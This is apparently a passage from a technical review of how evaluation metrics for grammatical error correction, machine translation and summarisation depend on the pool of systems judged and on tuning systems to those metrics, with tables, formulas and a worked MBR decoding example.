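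This system is weaker evidence that tuning makes systems cautious than it first appears. It had the lowest F₀.₅ in the competition (5.9%), so its caution did not bring a high score. An entry from the University of Franche-Comté, which used rules for three types of error and no such tuning, was almost as cautious, with a recall of 1.7%.

Cambridge did not tune its translation component, but it used the metric in a subtler way. In *Grammatical error correction using hybrid systems and type filtering*, Felice, Yuan and colleagues (2014) compared several versions of their system by F₀.₅ on the previous year's test set, which had one annotator, and then checked precision for each type of error. Precision was zero for three types (word reordering, run-on sentences and acronyms), so they filtered those corrections out. The filter removed 16 changes and raised F₀.₅ from 0.293 to 0.295, which was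 not statistically significant. The system had attempted 28 run-on corrections, none of which matched the annotator's. Some may have been valid, since a run-on sentence can be split in several ways, but the developers could not tell from the metric.

Tuning became more important after the competition. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2016), in *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction*, built M² into a standard tool for setting the weights of translation systems. A plain system scored between 35.2% and 38.4% when they tuned it to BLEU and 40.7% when they tuned it to M². Their best version reached 49.5%, while the previous record was 41.8%. It was one of the two systems that beat the imaginary perfect system. They also credit their tuning tools with most of the gains in two later systems by other researchers.

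The same paper contains the most direct observation of a metric suppressing corrections. Tuning a weak system to BLEU can produce one that blocks every change, because most of its changes make the sentence less similar to the reference. Systems with better training data did not have this problem. The observation supports the general mechanism, but it concerns BLEU, and M² was the better training target because it did not reward leaving a sentence unchanged.

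Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a neural system directly on GLEU. The system sampled 20 corrections for a sentence, and training made those with higher GLEU scores more likely. For 400 sentences, crowdworkers then ranked versions from eight sources, including the original sentence, a human correction and the output of the same network without GLEU training. On the test set, GLEU training raised the network's human rating from −0.11 to 0.11, on a scale where the human correction scored 1.57. Its GLEU score rose from 52.8 to 54.0. So tuning a system to a metric can lead people to prefer its output, and a higher score after tuning isn't necessarily inflated.

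Sakaguchi and colleagues then made the kind of inference that worries Choshen and Abend. GLEU and the crowdworkers agreed closely on the order of the eight entries, and the team took this as "corroborating the reliability of GLEU". However, one of the eight entries came from a system trained on GLEU. The agreement supports using GLEU to compare systems like these, but it provides little information about outputs that training on GLEU would have discouraged.

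### How MAEGE builds a test from human edits

MAEGE starts from a learner's sentence and an annotator's list of edits. The example in the validation paper begins "Social media makes our life patten so fast and left us less time". The annotator made three edits, and applying them one at a time gives a chain of four versions, including the original.

| Version | Edit added | Middle of the sentence |
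|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | makes our life patten so fast and left us |
| 1 | left → leave | makes our life patten so fast and leave us |
| 2 | makes → make | make our life patten so fast and leave us |
| 3 | life patten → pace of life | make our pace of life so fast and leave us |

Choshen and Abend assume that one version is better than another if it contains all of the other's edits and at least one more. Version 2 is therefore better than version 1, and no human judge has to confirm it. Three edits can be combined in eight ways, which form a structure called a lattice. The rule orders 19 of the 28 pairs of versions in this lattice. The other nine, such as the version with only "make" and the version with only "leave", are not compared.

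A metric then scores the versions. Suppose all the references keep the noun phrase and only correct its spelling, to "life pattern". A metric might score version 3 below versions 1 and 2. That puts two of the chain's six pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's *τ* is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. The metric also needs a source sentence, so MAEGE picks one of the four versions at random.

To imitate the ranking of whole systems, Choshen and Abend made 11 artificial corpora from the competition's test sentences. Corpus 0 contains the learners' original sentences. They made the others by applying a random selection of an annotator's edits to each sentence, with a target of one edit per sentence in corpus 1, two in corpus 2, and so on up to ten. A good metric should rank the corpora in order from 10 down to 0, and Spearman's *ρ* measures how closely its ranking matches that order. The edits came from the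 competition's two annotators, and corrections by eight other people served as references.

### Which valid corrections lower the score

MAEGE also allows a test for each type of error. Choshen and Abend collected pairs of versions that differ by one edit of a given type and averaged the change in score that the edit brings:

$$\Delta_{m,t} = \text{mean}\big[\,m(\text{with the edit}) - m(\text{without it})\,\big]$$

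Here *m* is the metric and *t* the type of error. A negative value means the metric penalises valid corrections of that type. GLEU has negative values for most types. It rewards corrections of verb forms (+0.030) and noun number (+0.025), but penalises corrections of sentence fragments (−0.143), dangling modifiers (−0.126) and modal verbs (−0.075). In one modal verb correction, the annotator inserts "may" in "as they not want to know". Several of the types with large penalties can be corrected in many ways.

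A single correction hardly changed the M² score, and no type of correction changed the average by more than 0.004. The largest drop was for corrections of run-on sentences, one of the types that the Cambridge team filtered out. A simple measure of closeness to the nearest reference, in characters, fell for 24 of the 27 types, which means that a valid correction by one person usually moved the sentence away from the nearest of eight other people's corrections.

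"Valid" here means that one annotator made the edit. The competition's two annotators made 2,397 and 3,331 changes to the same essays, and their agreement on which words needed correction was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.43). Some of the penalised edits may therefore have been optional. But this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given the companion paper's finding that people accept most rare corrections.

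### The test with the original sentence as source

In the regular version of MAEGE, the source is a random, partly corrected sentence, so an output can contain errors that its source does not, as if the system had introduced them. For the test that is supposed to show validation bias, Choshen and Abend always used the learner's original sentence as the source. Every change from source to output is then valid, although many errors may remain. They meant this to imitate systems that avoid false corrections even when that means missing errors.

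The results need to be compared with human rankings of the 2014 systems, which two groups produced. Both rankings have Cambridge and Adam Mickiewicz University in the top two places, but in opposite order. They disagree more about the unchanged text, which came fifth in the ranking reproduced in *GLEU Without Tuning* (2016) and tenth of 13 in the other. The judges for that second ranking agreed only weakly with one another (kappa 0.29) and not very well with themselves when they saw the same outputs again (0.46). Choshen and Abend combined both sets of judgments for the human column below. The figures below are all Spearman correlations.

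| Metric | Human rankings | MAEGE, random source | MAEGE, original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.945 |
| LT | 0.692 | 0.973 | 0.836 |
| M² | 0.626 | 0.060 | 0.882 |
| SARI | 0.596 | −0.545 | 0.800 |
| MAX-SARI | 0.552 | −0.809 | 0.772 |
| Closeness to nearest reference | 0.191 | −0.867 | −0.909 |
| BLEU | 0.143 | 0.564 | 0.845 |
| iBLEU | −0.059 | 0.418 | −0.872 |

LT needs no references and counts the errors that an open-source grammar checker finds. SARI comes from text simplification and scores the words that a system adds, deletes and keeps. Its variant MAX-SARI uses the best-matching reference. iBLEU combines an output's BLEU score against the references with its similarity to the source.

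M² goes from useless to very good and SARI from misleading to good, while iBLEU gets worse. LT does well in both settings. Choshen and Abend note that the metrics that gain from the original source are the ones that do better on the human rankings than in regular MAEGE. They infer that the cautious outputs of real systems may explain why the human rankings and MAEGE disagree.

Six of the eight metrics fit that pattern. BLEU gains from the original source but does worse on the human rankings than in regular MAEGE, and the reverse is true of closeness to the nearest reference. Using the original source instead of a random one reduces the average gap between the human column and MAEGE from 0.67 to 0.45, but the gap shrinks for only four metrics (M², LT and the two forms of SARI) and widens for the other four.

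Sampling noise accounts for some of the change in correlations. BLEU, LT and closeness to the nearest reference do not use the source, so a new source cannot affect their scores. BLEU's correlation still rose by 0.28, and unless the two runs differed in some other way, that rise came from drawing new random corpora. This is plausible because annotators made only about two changes per sentence, so the corpora with targets of eight, nine and ten edits must be nearly identical and can easily swap ranks. Noise could also explain GLEU's gain of 0.21, but the shifts for M², SARI and iBLEU are several times larger than BLEU's and are unlikely to be noise.

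The iBLEU result has a further problem. Choshen and Abend describe the metric as rewarding similarity to the source, but their formula subtracts that similarity. When the source is the original sentence, each added edit makes the output less similar to it, so the score should fall with more edits according to the description and rise according to the formula. The correlation of −0.872 fits the description.

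The human column is also imprecise. With 13 entries, the approximate 95% interval around M²'s 0.626 runs from 0.11 to 0.88. The two MAEGE results for M² (0.060 and 0.882) fall just outside opposite ends of that interval, so one can hardly tell from the human rankings which of the two settings resembles them more.

### What the simulation leaves out

In both settings, the 11 corpora range from no edits to as many as the annotator made. With a random source, however, outputs are often worse than the source, which never happens with the original source. M² gives zero both to an unchanged sentence and to one in which every change is wrong, so it cannot distinguish leaving a sentence alone from damaging it. Its performance therefore recovers when the original source is used.

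Real systems of the time made few changes, and many of those were wrong. For all but one of the 13 teams, at most 42% of the changes matched the annotations. Even allowing for valid corrections that the references lacked, these outputs were less clean than the simulated ones. In a competition, the source is also always the learner's own sentence, however many changes the systems make. This alone may explain part of the resemblance between the human rankings and the second setting. A more direct test of the argument would keep the original source and compare corpora with few corrections to corpora that cover the full range.

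For single sentences, changing the source made little difference. Kendall's *τ* moved from 0.213 to 0.223 for M² and from 0.222 to 0.184 for LT, and no metric's *τ* changed by more than 0.08. The large effects appear only when scores are averaged over a corpus and compared across corpora.

Some caution is also deliberate. The 2013 competition weighted precision and recall equally. Ng and colleagues gave precision more weight in 2014 because they thought users would reject a grammar checker that makes wrong suggestions. Kobayashi and colleagues add that wrong feedback is bad for language learning. The human rankings partly support this. In both, judges preferred the unchanged text to the output of several systems, and they placed the very cautious systems from Bombay and Franche-Comté higher than M² did. National Tsing Hua University's system had the fifth-best F₀.₅ of all 13 teams, but one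 group's judges ranked it twelfth of 13 entries, below the unchanged text.

A preference for precision justifies avoiding false corrections, but not valid ones that are missing from the references. The experiment with additional references suggests that metrics discourage these valid corrections too. Researchers cannot separate the two kinds of caution using the 2014 outputs.

The ordering by inclusion assumes that each edit improves the sentence whether or not the others are present, which is not always true. Ng and colleagues give the counterexample "Social network plays a role", which needs both "networks" and "play". With only the first edit it becomes "Social networks plays a role", which exchanges one error for another, but MAEGE would count this as an improvement. Version 1 in the table above, with "makes" and "leave", is a similar case. Choshen and Abend list among their assumptions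 both that edits are independent and that all errors count equally. Under the second assumption, a wrong article lowers their numerical quality scores as much as an unintelligible phrase does.

The edits also come from people who were asked to correct errors. Bryant and colleagues note that for most data sets in the field, annotators are asked to make only the smallest changes that make a text grammatical, which excludes the freer rewriting that can make it sound natural. MAEGE covers more types of correction than the 2014 systems attempted, but it has the same limitation.

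MAEGE's most serious gap is that it omits errors only machines make, such as producing a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Choshen and Abend acknowledge that this partly explains LT's excellent results. LT checks grammar and ignores meaning, so it would give a perfect score to any grammatical sentence, even one unrelated to what the learner wrote. They therefore say it needs a second metric for meaning. If developers adopted LT alone because of its 0.973 result and tuned their systems to it, they would be exploiting a fault that MAEGE cannot detect.

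For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that researchers still need people to judge real outputs, but they recommend running MAEGE as an additional test when resources permit.

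## Repeating a validation with a different set of systems

If a metric's agreement with human judgments depends on the systems being evaluated, that agreement should change when researchers validate the same metric on different systems. Studies of grammatical error correction, translation and summarisation have repeated validations in this way, mostly to update older ones rather than to test the argument about tuning.

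### Newer correction systems

Kobayashi and colleagues' collection of new judgments, SEEDA, uses sentences from the essays of the 2014 competition. The 12 entries in the basic pool are 11 neural systems and one set of corrections by human experts who changed as little as possible. Three native English speakers ranked up to five versions of a sentence at a time and separately judged the individual edits. Kobayashi and colleagues then validated 11 metrics on this pool and on the 2014 systems, leaving the uncorrected text out of both. The table gives Pearson correlations with the rankings of whole sentences.

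| Metric | 2014 systems | Newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| SOME | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| IMPARA | 0.961 | 0.911 |
| Scribendi Score | 0.890 | 0.631 |
| ERRANT | 0.738 | 0.557 |
| M² | 0.721 | 0.658 |
| GoToScorer | 0.691 | 0.929 |
| GLEU | 0.653 | 0.847 |

ERRANT resembles M² but finds the edits differently. IMPARA is a neural metric trained on learner sentences and their corrections, without human ratings. Scribendi Score combines a language model's estimate of how probable a sentence is with measures of its similarity to the source. The four metrics missing from the table are variants of M² and ERRANT, and their correlations fell too.

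GLEU had the lowest correlation of all 11 metrics on the 2014 systems and the fourth highest on the newer ones. GoToScorer moved from tenth to first, but by design it gives an error more weight if few systems corrected it, so its scores depend on which systems are in the pool. Spearman's *ρ* between the two rankings of the 11 metrics is 0.18. Without GLEU and GoToScorer it is 0.83, so those two metrics account for most of the change in ranking.

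None of these changes is statistically significant on its own. With 12 entries, the 95% interval around ERRANT's 0.557 runs from −0.02 to 0.86. The nine falls in correlation are also not independent, because six of the metrics are versions of M² or ERRANT. Noisier judgments are unlikely to explain the falls, since the SEEDA judges agreed with one another more than the 2015 judges did (kappa 0.41 against 0.29). A narrower range of quality is not an obvious explanation either. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the new pool and 0.16 in the old one, although these scores are relative to the entries compared.

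Kobayashi and colleagues think this happens because newer systems change more of each sentence and produce more fluent text, and because most metrics are bad at evaluating such corrections. Their results for three further entries support this.

### Fluent rewrites as outliers

Kobayashi and colleagues kept these three entries out of the basic pool because they lay far from the rest when plotted. They are the uncorrected text, a set of human corrections that freely rewrote sentences to sound natural, and the output of GPT-3.5, a language model given only two examples of the task. The next table shows how Pearson's *r* changes when the entries are added back.

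| Metric | Basic pool | With the uncorrected text | With the two fluent entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.791 | 0.928 | −0.239 |
| ERRANT | 0.697 | 0.925 | −0.502 |
| GLEU | 0.847 | 0.957 | −0.039 |
| SOME | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| IMPARA | 0.911 | 0.975 | 0.932 |

M² and ERRANT start higher here than in the first table because Kobayashi and colleagues compared them with the judgments of individual edits. On the basic pool, metrics that count edits agree more closely with those judgments than with rankings of whole sentences.

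Including the uncorrected text improves the result of every metric in the table. People ranked it last by a wide margin, and M² and ERRANT automatically give it the lowest possible score. This one easy comparison raises ERRANT from 0.697 to 0.925, almost level with SOME. The same entry would be a harder test on the 2014 pool, because judges there did not rank it last.

The fluent entries have the opposite effect on M², ERRANT and GLEU. In the rankings of whole sentences, people put the human rewrites first and GPT-3.5 second, far ahead of the third entry, but M² gives both low scores. The correlation drops partly because Pearson's *r* gives outliers heavy weight; M²'s Spearman correlation falls less, from 0.764 to 0.161. Missing references also explain some of the drop. Adding 11 sets of minimal corrections and three of fluent ones raises GLEU's correlation to 0.275, but M²'s only to −0.149.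 This is a weak test of whether more references would solve the problem, because three fluent rewrites per sentence cover very few of the possible ones.

Whether to call these entries outliers is partly a matter of arithmetic. Mathur and colleagues proposed a rule for translation that measures how far a system's human score *s* is from the median:

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\,|s - \text{median}(s)|}$$

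They discard a system if *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. For SEEDA's whole-sentence scores, *z* is 4.8 for the human rewrites, 3.6 for GPT-3.5 and −4.5 for the uncorrected text, so the rule would discard all three.

But Mathur and colleagues intended the rule mainly for very bad systems, which make a weak metric look good, so removing them makes the test harder. Removing the fluent entries from SEEDA instead makes the test easier for M², because M² misjudges those outputs most.

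GPT-3.5 is unusual only relative to the other entries. In a pool with ten language models, its output would be typical, and a cautious system from 2019 might be the outlier. The last column of the table is more useful than the first for comparing language models as correctors. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend the basic pool as the standard test, with the fluent entries added to test how well a metric evaluates fluent corrections.

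Choshen and Abend's argument predicts this pattern. M² scores agree fairly well with human judgments on systems from a field that has long used M² and similar scores, and the agreement disappears when the pool includes two entries from outside that practice. But those two entries are also the best in the pool and the most heavily rewritten, so the result does not show that tuning made the other 12 alike.

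### Language-model judges on the older systems

Correlations from different papers are not always comparable, even for the same metric on the same pool. Three research groups reported correlations of 0.951, 0.303 and 0.890 for Scribendi Score on the 2014 systems. *GEC-METRICS* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) therefore put ten metrics into one software library and reran them on both pools. SOME and IMPARA again did well throughout, and ERRANT's correlation again turned negative with the fluent entries included (−0.592 against whole-sentence rankings).

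The surprising results came from the language-model judges, which nobody had tried on the 2014 systems before. They rated each corrected sentence, and the table gives their system-level Pearson correlations.

| Judge | 2014 systems | SEEDA, basic pool | SEEDA with fluent entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.073 | 0.848 | 0.322 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.205 | 0.776 | 0.461 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.247 | 0.920 | 0.788 |

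The small number of systems could explain the changes for ERRANT or SOME, but the other differences between the first two columns are too large for that. A researcher with only SEEDA's basic pool would conclude that Qwen2.5 is as good a judge as SOME. On the 2014 systems, Qwen2.5's judgments are misleading, while SOME reaches 0.957.

Another possible explanation is the way scores are combined into one figure per system, since the failure appears only after that step. When the same judges compare single sentences, they do no worse on the older pool. GPT-4o mini picks the correction that people prefer in 67% of pairs from the 2014 systems and in 61% of pairs from SEEDA. People's rankings come from many pairwise comparisons, whereas most metrics average their scores, and the two methods can order systems differently. Goto and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models' ability to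 evaluate corrections does not necessarily carry over from one pool to another.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) still rely on SEEDA in *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*, which describes a version of ERRANT that gives partial credit when an edit changes a sentence's meaning in much the same way as a reference edit. They set its parameters on the judgments of the 2014 systems so that they could keep SEEDA for testing. They found the clearest gains with the fluent entries included, so a validation on the basic pool alone would have understated the new metric's advantage.

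They also tested it on six systems that corrected text by native writers, which has fewer errors to fix. This is useful because it varies the text as well as the systems. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tests its metric mainly on SEEDA, again with and without the fluent entries.

*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) trained a small language model as a metric to predict SEEDA's human preferences. The model learned from four fifths of the pairs and was right on 81% of the remaining fifth. Because the split was by pair and not by system, outputs from the same system can appear in both parts. The 81% therefore measures accuracy on new comparisons from the same pool of systems. Leaving out whole systems would be a better test of how the metric treats new ones.

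### Translation: rule-based systems and bad systems

Translation researchers met the same problem with BLEU. In 2006 Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a rule-based system, with two statistical systems they had trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament. They used all the data for the first and tuned it by Och's method. For the second they used only one sixty-fourth of the data, an amount they chose to put its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 of each system's translations from French for fluency and for how much of the meaning they preserved. The ratings showed that BLEU greatly underestimated Systran.

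Tuning is one possible reason, since Systran's rules were not tuned to BLEU. Another is vocabulary, since the references were parliamentary proceedings and the statistical systems had learned their wording from the same source. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU only for tracking changes to one system, setting a system's weights, and comparing systems that use similar methods. Using BLEU to set weights, however, makes systems more alike as measured by BLEU.

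Mathur and colleagues also tested the effect of outliers by repeatedly drawing ten of the 22 English-to-German systems from 2019. Whenever the ten included the worst system, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97 with human judgments. When the ten included neither of the pool's two outliers, the correlations depended much more on which systems were drawn. Both studies date from an earlier period of translation technology, but similar effects appear with current metrics.

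### Adequacy and fluency in translation pools

A translation should be adequate (convey the content of the source) and fluent (read naturally). In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the usual pools of systems test metrics equally on both. They used the expert error annotations from five test sets of the 2023 and 2024 translation competitions, with 12 to 17 systems each. Each error carries penalty points according to its type and severity, and they added up the points for adequacy errors and fluency errors separately.

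In 26 to 33% of system pairs, one system is more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric that gives a single score can't match both rankings. The overall human score orders 96% of pairs the same way as the adequacy score and 76% the same way as the fluency score. A metric validated against the overall score is therefore mainly tested on adequacy.

This can happen for two reasons. Annotators and the scoring scheme may simply treat adequacy errors as more serious, which is a legitimate preference. Alternatively, the systems in the pool may differ a lot in adequacy and be much the same in fluency. To separate the two, Shayegh and colleagues calculated an *F*-statistic for each aspect:

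$$F = \frac{\text{variation between the systems' averages}}{\text{variation among the translations of each system}}$$

Doubling the penalty for every adequacy error would multiply the numerator and denominator of *F* by the same factor, so *F* depends only on how clearly the systems in the pool differ, not on how severe the penalties are. Averaged over the five test sets, *F* is 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency. The choice of systems thus favours metrics that are good at measuring adequacy, in addition to any preference the annotators have.

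Shayegh and colleagues then built pools of systems with a different balance, without collecting any new judgments. Suppose three systems translated a sentence with adequacy penalties of 0, 2 and 5. The first artificial system gets the translation with a penalty of 0, the second gets the 2, and the third gets the 5. Doing this for every sentence produces one system that is always the most adequate, one that is always the least adequate, and others in between. Sorting by fluency penalties instead gives a second set of artificial systems.

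Graham and Liu created hybrid systems by mixing the translations of real systems without regard to quality. This left the pattern of differences in the pool almost unchanged, whereas sorting the translations by one aspect changes it drastically.

| Pool | *F*, adequacy | *F*, fluency | Overall score agrees with adequacy | Overall score agrees with fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real systems | 38.5 | 7.7 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
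| Sorted by adequacy | 213.3 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Sorted by fluency | 7.5 | 165.1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Both sorted sets | 93.6 | 72.4 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The last two columns give pairwise accuracy. Shayegh and colleagues chose the pool in the bottom row as their balanced one. Even in that pool, the overall score follows adequacy more than fluency because adequacy errors carry heavier penalties. The researchers deliberately kept that preference.

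They measured the remaining imbalance with a transformation of the difference between two *p*-values. This is a doubtful choice, because both *p*-values are practically zero when systems differ clearly in both respects, even if they differ much more in one than in the other. The measure is about the same for the real systems (0.12) as for a pool that adds the adequacy-sorted systems to them (0.13), although the ratio of the two *F*-statistics is 5 to 1 in one case and 23 to 1 in the other. The *F*-statistics are easier to interpret, and they show that the chosen pool is far better balanced than the original.

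Changing the pool also changed the order of 13 metrics. The table shows pairwise accuracy with the overall human score and the metric's rank.

| Metric | Real systems | Balanced pool |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4th) | 0.847 (1st) |
| MetricX-24 | 0.880 (5th) | 0.820 (5th) |
| MetricX, retrained | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| FluencyX | 0.697 (13th) | 0.676 (12th) |

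CometKiwi is a relative of COMET that needs no reference, and MetricX is another neural metric trained on human ratings. Shayegh and colleagues retrained MetricX using only the error annotations. CometKiwi is ahead of this retrained version by 0.027 on the real systems but behind it by 0.028 on the balanced pool. The published MetricX-24 also overtakes CometKiwi on the balanced pool, by a smaller margin. A second measure, which accounts for how certain each comparison is, shows the same reversal between CometKiwi and the retrained MetricX.

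Shayegh and colleagues attribute this to how much each metric favors adequacy over fluency. In pairs from the real systems where the two conflict, CometKiwi agrees with adequacy 78% of the time and the retrained MetricX 58%. A pool that mostly tests adequacy would therefore make CometKiwi look better than it is.

The explanation fits these two metrics but not all the others. Shayegh and colleagues trained AdequacyX on adequacy errors alone, as an extreme case for comparison, and it came first on the balanced pool. FluencyX, which they trained on fluency errors, gained only one place. The results show that the order of metrics depends on the pool, but a metric's leaning toward adequacy or fluency is at best part of the reason.

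The balanced pool is also artificial, as Shayegh and colleagues acknowledge. No real system produces the least adequate available translation every time. Sorting by human scores also builds the annotators' mistakes into the artificial systems, because the top one collects the translations that annotators judged too leniently. The figures are averages over five test sets, and the results for individual sets are considerably noisier. Still, both pools contain the same translations with the same ratings, so differences in judges or source texts cannot explain the change in order.

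### Summarisation: newer systems and better summaries

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* compares metrics on summarisation systems from competitions in 2008 and 2009 and on 25 neural systems. MoverScore, which compares texts by their representations in a neural network, and JS-2, which compares how often word pairs occur, did best on the older systems. On the 11 newer systems that copy sentences from the article, their Pearson correlations were only about 0.1. ROUGE-2 was significantly better than all the other metrics on the 14 newer systems that write their own sentences.

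These reversals are larger than SEEDA's but harder to interpret, because the articles, references and method of judging changed along with the systems. The older competitions used summaries of several documents at once, with several references for each, whereas the newer data have one article and one reference per summary.

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, tried to anticipate future systems instead. He used a genetic algorithm to imitate developers who tune their systems to a standard metric. The algorithm recombines sentences from the source documents and keeps the combinations that score best. He ran it separately for five metrics, producing 160,523 summaries. He then selected those that beat an older summariser, LexRank, on at least one metric, about 102 per topic.

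In the older human-judged data, ROUGE-2 and JS-2 rank summaries very similarly, with a Kendall's *τ* of 0.887. Among Peyrard's selected summaries, *τ* is 0.284. For ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared sequence of words, *τ* falls from 0.532 to −0.187. People had not judged the optimised summaries, so the experiment shows that metrics can agree much less on optimised summaries, but not which metrics still agree with people.

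Bhandari and colleagues found similar disagreement in every narrow range of scores, and their reply is partly convincing here. Peyrard had considered the width of the range and noted that his selected summaries cover 38% of the full range of scores, about as much as the human-judged ones (35%). His selection rule may matter more than the width, because a summary with a low score on one metric can stay in only if it has a high score on another. This lowers the correlation between metrics, as in the university admissions example.

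Bhandari and colleagues sampled from Peyrard's summaries but grouped them by their average score over several metrics. In the top third, *τ* between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.49. Their figures are somewhat too high because they averaged only the statistically significant correlations, but the contrast with Peyrard's negative values suggests that his results were largely due to how he chose the summaries.

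In their 2022 study, Deutsch and colleagues kept the same summaries and human judgments but changed which pairs of systems they counted. When they counted only pairs with similar scores, ROUGE-1's agreement with people nearly disappeared. On one of their two datasets, the systems' ROUGE scores fall into three groups about five points apart, and most of the metric's apparent success comes from distinguishing these groups. They also computed the metric scores on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human judgments, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other.

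A group of metrics that check summaries for false statements fails even more clearly. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, examined two of them, FactCC and DAE, on 16 systems. They compared these with density, a crude measure of the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copying is a fairly safe way to avoid false statements, but density cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one when neither is copied. The table shows how often each measure picks the more truthful of two systems.

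| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of truthful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Across the whole pool of systems, the two neural metrics are no better than counting copied words. Among systems that copy little but are still rated highly for truthfulness, all three measures do worse than chance. The reason appears to be that DAE's scores on individual summaries correlate more strongly with density, a measure of copying, than with people's ratings (0.76 versus 0.38).

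Durmus and colleagues tested this explanation by training a metric so that its internal representation of a summary carried as little information about density as possible. It reached 59% on the difficult pairs, compared with 28% for a version without this training. The number of difficult pairs is small, but this experiment comes closer than most to identifying the feature that makes a metric depend on its pool. A metric that relies on density can still look accurate on the pool because most of the more truthful systems in it also copy more.

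### What else changes with the pool

These comparisons all support the claim that a metric's agreement with people depends on which systems are being evaluated, but none isolates the effect of tuning, because other things also changed.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed, apart from any tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 and newer correction systems | Source essays, metrics | Age, quality, number of edits, judges |
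| SEEDA with and without fluent entries | Essays, judges, 12 entries | Quality and style |
| Systran and statistical systems | Test sentences, judges | Method of translation, training data |
| Real and artificial translation systems | Translations, human ratings | How translations are grouped into systems |
| Older and newer summarisers | Metrics | Documents, references, method of judging |

Age is the hardest of these to separate from tuning. Neural correction systems differ from those of 2014 in architecture and amount of training data, and both differences would change the outputs even without any tuning. It is also unclear which of the two pools developers tuned more. Some of the 2014 teams tuned to F₀.₅. Developers of newer systems rely heavily on ERRANT, according to Goto and colleagues, but nobody has measured how much this shaped their outputs.

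Scribendi Score provides a partial check because it dates from 2021 and several of the systems in SEEDA are older, so their developers cannot have tuned to it. In Goto and colleagues' reruns, its correlation with human judgments fell from 0.855 on the 2014 systems to 0.620 on the newer ones, a larger drop than ERRANT's, from 0.647 to 0.539. A metric can therefore lose agreement with people on a new pool of systems even if nobody tuned those systems to it. Tuning to M² or ERRANT may still have shaped the newer pool, but showing this would require comparing the same system with and without the tuning.

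## Translation experiments with systems tuned to a metric

Translation researchers have compared the same system with and without a metric's influence, a comparison that is missing for grammatical error correction. In most of these experiments, they use a metric to choose among the system's candidate translations, which leaves the system itself unchanged. Besides BLEU and COMET, the experiments use chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings to compare an output with a reference.

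### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal and colleagues write the score that a metric *M* gives to a translation as

$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x), r)$$

where *x* is the source text, *h*(*x*) the system's output and *r* the reference. Metric interference means that the output itself depends on a metric:

$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x; M'), r)$$

Here *M′* is either *M* or a related metric, one that agrees with *M* for reasons other than their shared agreement with people.

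Interference is direct if *M′* picks the output from several candidates during translation. It is indirect if *M′* has shaped the system's weights *θ*, so that the output is *h*(*x*; *θ*(*M′*)), as when developers select training data by metric score or train a system to produce high-scoring translations. Keeping only the system changes that raise a score is also indirect interference, although Pombal and colleagues did not study that case. They expected direct interference to distort evaluation more than indirect interference.

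### MBR decoding with three candidates

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is the most common form of direct interference in these studies. A system has no reference when it translates a new text, so the other candidates stand in for one. For a set of candidates *C* and a metric *u*, MBR decoding chooses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{y' \in C,\; y' \neq y} u(y, y')$$

Suppose a German notice says that a shop has been closed since 14 May, and a system produces three English candidates. The scores are invented.

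| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The shop is closed since 14 May. | – | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| B: The shop has been closed since 15 May. | 0.86 | – | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| C: Since 14 May the shop is closed. | 0.82 | 0.74 | – | 0.78 |

MBR decoding picks B, which has the best grammar but the wrong date, although the other two candidates have the right one. B wins because the metric does not penalize differences in dates. If it deducted 0.10 whenever two dates differ, the averages would be 0.77, 0.74 and 0.73, and A would win.

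Reranking, a method that takes less compute, scores each candidate against the source with a metric that needs no reference and selects the one with the highest score. It doesn't compare the candidates with one another.

### How much of the gain is real

A simple model shows what to expect when a metric does the choosing. Let a candidate's score be *m* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is its quality and *e* the metric's error. Among the candidates for one sentence, let both be normally distributed and unrelated, with variances of 1 and 3. Score and quality then correlate at 0.5. The share of the score gain that reflects better quality is

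$$\frac{\text{gain in } q}{\text{gain in } m} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Suppose a researcher then checks the chosen translations with a second metric that is equally accurate and whose errors have covariance *c* with those of the first. The ratio of the second metric's gain to the first's is (*σ<sub>q</sub>*² + *c*)/(*σ<sub>q</sub>*² + *σ<sub>e</sub>*²). With 20 candidates per sentence, the average gains are as follows.

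| Measure | *c* | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Metric that made the choice | – | 3.7 |
| Quality | – | 0.9 |
| Related second metric | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Unrelated second metric | 0 | 0.9 |
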